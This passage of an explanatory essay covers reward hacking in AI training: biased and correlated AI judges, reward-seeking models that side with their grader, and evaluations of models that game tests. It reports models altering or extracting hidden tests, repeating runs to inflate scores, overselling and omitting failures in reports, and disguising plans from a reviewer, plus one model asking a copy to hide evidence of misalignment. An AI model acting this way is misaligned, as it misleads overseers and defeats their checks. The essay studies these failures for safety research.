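The rubric's writer could require the result for all participants, but only if she had noticed the problem in the paper. She could also add a general criterion, such as "gives the reader an accurate picture", but the judge would then have to make the overall judgement that the rubric was supposed to break into simpler parts.

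### What changes when the judge is an AI

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can read all forty pages of the lease for every answer it marks, so it is more likely than a rater with three minutes to notice clause 31. This works only if the developers give it the lease. A judge that receives only the answer has the same problem as the reward models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which never received the story.

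AI judges share other weaknesses with human raters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists biases of AI judges that include favouring answers that are longer, flatter the user, or are full of specific numbers and technical terms. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI judges and people. AI judges probably acquired some of these biases from human writing and ratings, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI evaluators favoured vague and sycophantic answers more strongly than human annotators did.

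Using a single AI judge also removes the variety among raters. Suppose a trick fools 30% of human raters. A reward model trained on their choices will probably give the trick little or no extra reward, because most raters reject it. But a trick that works on the AI judge earns full marks every time.

Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Kohli (2026), who found that nine frontier judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The standard formula for the effective number of votes from $n$ judges is

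$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Getting two votes from nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A panel of the best available judges may therefore judge most answers accurately but share errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

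### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

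Before training, the weak judge credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in about 10% of its medical judgements. During training, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a policy that has trained against it.

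Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer included only one of two required elements, when they inferred a claim that the answer never stated, or when the answer merely touched on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly found that judges sometimes gave credit for entirely absent content throughout training.

The stronger judge did not prevent the second kind of failure. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it compared overall quality without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had improved completeness by about one point on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

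Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

The verdicts without rubrics also came from AI judges, so they do not directly measure true quality. But AI judges usually favour longer answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones, which makes the result more convincing. The judges also had to score conciseness, however, which may have made them stricter about length.

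### Making up for a missed decision

Adding up points can give a misleading summary the same score as an accurate one, even if the rubric includes the most important criterion. Suppose the rubric for the sleep trial adds three points for reporting the result for all participants, and one point each for naming the funder, earlier studies and planned research. The misleading summary can earn 13 points out of 16 by including the three minor details, the same score as an accurate summary that omits them.

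*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical training. A four-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as stating clearly that they need emergency care. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

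Shortening the answers by 42% hardly changed the result, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria, and giving points only to answers that met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of this method also cancelled a group's points for serious failures, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. An AI judge applied all the criteria, so doctors might find a smaller or larger decline.

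Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In the same study, two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found small improvements on question answering, which also showed up in outside judges' scores. The average score from one such judge rose from 0.637 to 0.648. The danger is probably greatest on tasks like medical advice, where one omission can outweigh everything else in the answer.

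Training can also exploit a judge that is stronger than the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that an eight-billion-parameter policy, with enough training, learned patterns that fooled the much stronger judges GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or exactly which of the judge's biases the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this in June 2026 by adding a known bias to the reward. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, which gave the "clean" reward. A second judge looked for a particular feature and added half a point if it found one:

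$$R^{\text{train}} = R^{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}$$

The researchers planted four biases, one at a time, while training a four-billion-parameter model on either general instructions or medical questions. The table shows the training step at which reward hacking began in each of the eight runs.

| Feature that earned the bonus | General instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
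| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Kind or reassuring phrases | Never | 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Never |

In the six runs with reward hacking, the training reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The average gap between the two rewards is half the share of answers with the feature, so it can't exceed 0.5. Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the step where the gap passed about 0.1 and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. For the fixed format, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the format spread gradually.

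The damage also appeared on tests without the bonus. Training on the clean reward raised the medical model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the other two biases it exploited, the model scored 43.2 and 44.4, so it still improved, but less than with the clean reward.

The policy exploited a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit that bias. Reassuring phrases were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful medical answers, and the policy exploited them by step 68. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because ordinary training reinforces whatever accompanies good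 answers, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

### Finding the shortcut in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to detect reward hacking from the training logs. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that the policy might be using, measured how common the shortcut was at different training steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

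The best version detected hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of this error came from the fixed-format run, where its estimate of step 383 was still within the plausible range. Two simpler monitors, which examined the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent cost only about five cents per run.

The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the medical run that rewarded particular phrases, for instance, it labelled the problem as growing length, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". The published comparison covers only the six runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

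To check the clean reward, two of the researchers sampled 24 evaluation steps from different runs and scored the answers themselves. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1. Errors in the clean reward don't affect the measured gap, because the clean reward appears in both scores and cancels out, but they matter for the claim that quality stopped improving. The check gives that claim some support, though it was small and the researchers used the same rubrics as the judge. They could therefore confirm that the judge applied the rubrics much as a person would, but not that the rubrics captured everything that makes an answer good.

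The planted biases were also probably stronger and simpler than most natural ones. The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a bias in its judge without being instructed to, but it does not show how much bias ordinary judges add to the reward.

### Stumbling on a loophole and aiming at the grader

The run that rewarded reassuring phrases in answers to general instructions shows a limit of learning by trial and error. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for such phrases, it produced them 98.7% of the time. But it rarely used them unasked, so training had little to reinforce and the shortcut never spread. A model that believed its judge liked these phrases could have used them in its first answer.

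*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader (whatever process scores its output) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can reward hack without doing this. For example, a coding model can learn to skip difficult tests because doing so earned reward in the past, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

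A model with a simple habit of praising its answers is hard to tell apart from a reward-seeking model during training because both earn high rewards. They behave differently when their beliefs about the judge change. If they learned that the judge now disliked self-praise, the model with the habit would probably continue, but the reward-seeking model would stop.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to test four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what the grader rewarded. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies could not simply imitate one.

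Telling a model only about the grader would not have been enough. If it learned that the grader liked a certain coding style, it might assume that users liked that style too and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, and reversed them for a second copy. For a coding style $f$, they measured

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

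The first term is how often a copy uses the style when it believes the grader $G$ prefers that style and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The second is how often the other copy uses the style when it believes the reverse. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, how much the model favored one over the other changed much less across checkpoints. The trend was therefore not just a growing tendency to act on any preference described in the documents.

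The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the work. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
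|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports.

Training a model to exploit faulty tests also seems to make it more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models in a setting where they learned to alter the tests that graded their code. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

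Reward-seeking makes reward hacking harder to correct. If a model praises its own answers out of habit, developers can stop rewarding self-praise and the habit should fade. A reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader doesn't reward self-praise, and still look for whatever the next grader rewards. It may also do well on a safety test because it expects the test to reward honesty, then behave differently when it expects that nobody is checking.

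The experiment does not show how common this is in models trained on human approval. It covered one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents described an automatic code grader instead of a human rater or a rubric judge. The checkpoints also had not gone through the safety training that released models receive. Training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, and later checkpoints might have learned more from the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations for the trend and found that none accounted for it.

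The results also don't show why a model sides with its grader. It might treat a high score as an end in itself, or as a way to avoid being changed by further training. A model of either kind would change its behavior if it learned that the grader's preferences had changed, so this test can't distinguish them.

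## How current models behave on hard-to-check work

The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested mostly wrote short programs for an automatic grader. People now also give models jobs that run for hours or days, such as reproducing a research paper, where no automatic check covers the whole result. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his experience giving such jobs to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their work, left problems out of their reports, and stopped early but claimed to have finished.

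### Reports that leave out what went wrong

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could start one task while waiting for another. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because they only ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility, which made the unfinished work sound like a design choice.

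Another time, a setup script for new machines printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model told Greenblatt the job was done. He also asked a model to combine several solutions that other copies of it had produced in parallel. One solution scored well only because it cheated. The model merged it with the rest without mentioning the cheating, and he wasted time tuning the result.

In all three cases, the model gave the right answer as soon as Greenblatt asked directly, so it had enough information to report the problem. The same was true of the agents in an earlier study, which mostly stopped claiming false success when they had to follow rules about evidence. Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear and obviously intentional lies. In one example that comes close, he let a model stop work only after it wrote a sentence confirming that it had gone through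 a checklist, and it sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't.

He also had other copies of the model review the work. This helped, but the reviewers often accepted the write-up's claims and occasionally missed the kind of cheating he had told them to look for. Their scores could be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

Greenblatt's essay describes one practitioner's experience and gives few numbers. He pushes models to their limits, often with no person involved during the work, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see fewer of these problems. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. He also can't always tell whether a model is misaligned or just not good enough at the task. Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. He suspects that both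 changes have mundane explanations, since Opus 4.6 can work with more text at once and he had started giving it harder tasks.

He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar ones would persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.

### Possible causes of the overselling

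Greenblatt's main guess is that reinforcement learning rewarded apparent success, because graders can't see everything that is missing from hard-to-check work. The models tended to skip difficult parts that a program couldn't easily check. A model would learn to do this if a visible failure earned less reward than an unnoticed omission. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts the same behavior whenever a rater scores silence above a visible error.

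This is a reasonable inference from the behaviour, but Greenblatt didn't have access to the training. The graders may have been AI judges rather than people. Some of the behaviour can also be explained without a misled grader. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can process at once. If training penalised long runs or cut them off, the model could have learned to finish early for that reason alone.

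Greenblatt describes reports whose long lists of achievements and rows of checkmarks imply that unfinished work is done. Training for approval from a person or an AI judge explains these reports better than early stopping does, but the models might instead be imitating the confident summaries in their training data. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the same model with graders who see different amounts of the work, then compare the reports.

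### Cheating on coding tasks

Developers measure a cruder kind of false success by giving models coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, where the right response is to report failure. According to 2026 system cards cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples.

These rates measure different things. A model that tampered with a test and openly reported it would count towards the first rate but not the second. Instructions probably matter too. According to Greenblatt, Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate he describes as similar to that of earlier models. None of these figures measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed.

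There is no directly comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed GPT-5.5. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests frontier models, detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run in its standard setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

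METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported a figure over twenty times as high. METR does not consider any of its estimates for this model robust, since even the lower one has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

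A model can learn from automatic rewards to exploit tests, with no person judging its work, so training on human approval is not the obvious cause of this behaviour. Anthropic showed this in a 2025 experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to deceive people about its goals and weaken code for detecting misaligned models, although nobody had trained it to do either.

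RLHF then only partly corrected the model, which behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work. This training on approval didn't cause the misalignment, but made it harder to notice for anyone who judged the model by its conversations.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked about such strategies, the models rejected them and showed that they knew users didn't want them, so the cheating in these cases did not come from misunderstanding the request.

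### Low rates on a public benchmark

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than two other companies' models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. The benchmark measures how often agents exploit weaknesses in a task's objective or scoring without doing the intended work. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the much higher rates for the other two companies' models.

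| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Impossible coding tasks, by default | Tried to cheat in 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | Impossible coding tasks | Falsely claimed completion in 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | Cheated in about 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Cheated in 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Cheated in 4.1% |
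| Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Cheated in 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Cheated in 62.8% |

The 45% and 4% cheating rates for Anthropic's models in this table come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure an improvement. But cheating rates on the same test vary enough between companies to suggest that training capable agents doesn't inevitably produce this kind of cheating.

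Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among its clients, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. To address such concerns, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and publishes the results along with a conflict-of-interest policy. Google DeepMind and xAI also got poor results despite being clients.

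Even the low rates add up, as Gray Swan warns, because agents get such opportunities many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time has a 98% chance.

### What a fall in detected cheating can mean

A benchmark can count cheating accurately only when its designers can recognise it. Where they can, a low score is good evidence that the model rarely cheats in that kind of situation. On hard-to-supervise work, recognising a misleading answer is the difficult part, so the rate that people observe is roughly

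$$\text{detected rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{chance of detection}$$

Suppose a model misleads its reviewers in 20% of its research reports. Half of those reports leave out a failed experiment, which reviewers always notice. The other half use a comparison chosen to flatter the model's method, which reviewers never notice. Reviewers therefore find problems in 10% of all reports. The developers then penalise the omissions until they disappear. If the model replaces them with honest reporting, it misleads reviewers in 10% of reports. If it replaces them with flattering comparisons, the rate stays at 20%. Reviewers find no problems in either case, so they can't tell which has happened.

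The switch has occurred in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, whose simulated assistant learned to talk users out of booking when false booking confirmations were filtered out. But it isn't inevitable. A model that stops cheating on coding tasks may have learned a more general habit of reporting failures honestly, which could carry over to work that nobody can check. Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't test whether this happens.

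METR similarly found the visible misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggests OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions there. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

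On METR's view, many faults and few faults are both grounds for concern, so it can seem that no result would be reassuring. Evidence of how well reviewers detect faults would help. An evaluator could plant known errors in finished work and count how many the reviewers find, or check a sample of difficult cases with a slower, more reliable method. If reviewers still find the planted errors while the number of other errors falls, the improvement is probably real, at least for errors like the planted ones.

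Models can also score well on one benchmark and frustrate users on harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a separate test, reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0%. Greenblatt's complaints were mainly about two models, one of which was Opus 4.5, from the same generation as Sonnet 4.5. The two are different models, so the comparison is limited. But most of his complaints concern overselling rather than exploits, and a benchmark of exploits may miss these problems.

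### Research write-ups that someone could check

Epoch AI, a research group, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for post-training and gave each model 3,000 hours on graphics processors (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Such research is normally hard to judge, but Epoch AI designed the test so that it could find out what the models had really achieved. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method that neither model had seen.

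On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only legitimate gains. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups reported inflated results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. If a method's scores vary around its true level with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

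The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions weren't directly untrue. A reader who had only the write-ups would have had little reason to doubt them. Epoch could correct them because it had the code, the models' reasoning, and a known human result for comparison.

The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, a method whose paper was probably in its training data. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but left SDPO out of its account of where its method came from.

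The models gamed a numerical score by repeating runs, which a model could learn to do without human raters. Training on approval is a more natural explanation for what the write-ups left out, since a reader who likes a striking result can't penalise an omission she doesn't know about. But human researchers also oversell novelty and leave out failed runs, and the models may have learned these habits from human papers. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally or were confused.

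Poor judgement can produce similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a study in which agents worked for up to six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, though they knew that an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. The agents had found many of the same faults when reviewing their own drafts, but they responded mainly by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. A model optimizing only for approval would have had good reason to spend the rest on a better paper, so these agents seem to have lacked the skill or persistence to improve their work.

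Integrity problems also seem to be common in AI-written papers. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), researchers examined 135 such papers and found integrity defects in 84% of them. The study also showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### How AI-written safety research could be persuasive and wrong

These failures would be most dangerous in research on whether AI systems are safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The agents and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps to assess its successor.

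Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong, because nobody can directly measure how a powerful model will behave when it could do serious harm. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in artificial scenarios, and judge what the results imply. People are bad at such judgements, so agents trained on human judgement will make errors that reviewers don't catch. Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot.

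Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others, so reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors without more getting through. Suppose a model writes a paper with ten errors and reviewers catch eight. After training, it makes only one of those eight, plus the same two that reviewers miss. Reviewers now catch a third of the errors instead of 80%, but two still get through, as before. The research becomes more misleading only if training adds errors that reviewers miss, or if reviewers who find fewer faults start to trust the rest more. Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers won more approval after training, but the model in their setup usually couldn't work out the right answer.

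Agents may also make mistakes unlike those of people. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. This mistake is easy to look for once someone has thought of it. Their more worrying example is that models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would never check. So far, though, the documented failures are ones that people also make and reviewers know to look for, such as repeating an experiment until it gives a good result and exaggerating its novelty.

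The case for correlated errors is stronger. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory fails for the new model and invalidates them all. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, roughly 500,000 times higher. Treating the papers as independent evidence would miss this, even if each paper's stated uncertainty is accurate.

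Copies of one model share theories, as human researchers do, but they also share weights and training data. Earlier studies found correlated errors even between models from different developers. Training on approval adds to this correlation when several agents learn from the same reward model, but the rest would remain even with a perfect reward.

Agents can produce far more research than people can read, and hurried reviewers miss more errors, so these problems get worse if checking can't keep up. But AI can also check research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%.

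This is substantial evidence against the idea that errors in AI-written papers will mostly go undetected. It applies to errors that fit the researchers' written classification, in a test set with one error per paper. A false assumption that everyone in a field shares, like the nineteenth-century belief in the aether, wouldn't appear in such a test because nobody would have marked it as an error.

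Finally, future research may rest on arguments whose concepts are too unfamiliar for people to follow. A computer can check a formal proof that no one understands, but the claim that a model is safe in the real world isn't a formal theorem. Reviewers could refuse to accept any argument they don't understand, but they might not if earlier assessments from the same agents had turned out well and a competitor was about to release its own model. This part of the argument concerns systems that don't exist yet, so there is no direct evidence for or against it.

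These reasons make it plausible that safety research could mislead people without any human or AI trying to sabotage it. They don't establish how likely this is, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate a probability. Their argument also depends heavily on errors being hard to correct in time, since an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

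### AI researchers working to fixed tests

AI agents have already done useful safety research where people chose the tests in advance. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known failures of small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared the results.

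Several rules made the scores hard to game. The agents never saw the test questions or copied answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Each model failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary mean of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

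On another benchmark that the agents didn't know about, the leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were often partial. For example, two runs of the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

After an average of 6.4 hours, the best AI methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. People had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

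In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best training data, some 2,400 examples, had raised the Opus model's score in an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the comparison doesn't extend to alignment in general.

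These results are evidence against blanket suspicion of AI-produced safety research. They are compatible with the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which concerns work without such tests and which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing measurable failures. The study also gives some evidence of correlated research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking 95% used preference optimisation. The researchers attribute this to the dominant published work, so human habits may explain it as much as shared weights do.

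The agents also cheated occasionally. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, as the models in Epoch's test did. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The agents were trying to raise a benchmark score, so most of this is weak evidence about training on human approval. Disguising a plan to get it past a reviewer is closer to gaming human approval, although the reviewer was another AI.

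The 2.4% is again a rate of detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so it could have missed a trick for the same reason that an agent treated it as acceptable. This risk is smaller for the main results, because the hidden benchmark and the tests on larger models would expose most methods that didn't work. There is no such test for a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to optimise in that case.

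## Ways to make approval track quality

The agents that Chen and colleagues tested had fixed benchmarks. Most hard-to-supervise work has no such benchmark, so a developer must either improve people's judgement of it or train on something else. The agreement penalty, the filters on user feedback and the models of raters' beliefs are all meant to correct a reward after someone has misjudged an answer. The four approaches below change what the rater sees, when she gives her rating, or which tasks the model trains on.

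### Critiques that point out flaws

With AI critiques, a second model lists possible faults in an answer, and the rater reads the list before giving her rating. The rest of RLHF stays the same. The method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. For example, a rater with three minutes can't read a forty-page lease, but she can read clause 31 if the critique points to it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary said that a story about a king was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In summaries written to mislead, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

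Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without explaining what was wrong with it. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and explaining flaws closes as models grow, so a rater may never learn of some flaws that the model can detect.

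Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT on human ratings of its critiques. This could have taught it to write critiques that merely sound right. To reduce this risk, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. When the contractors compared critiques, they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse.

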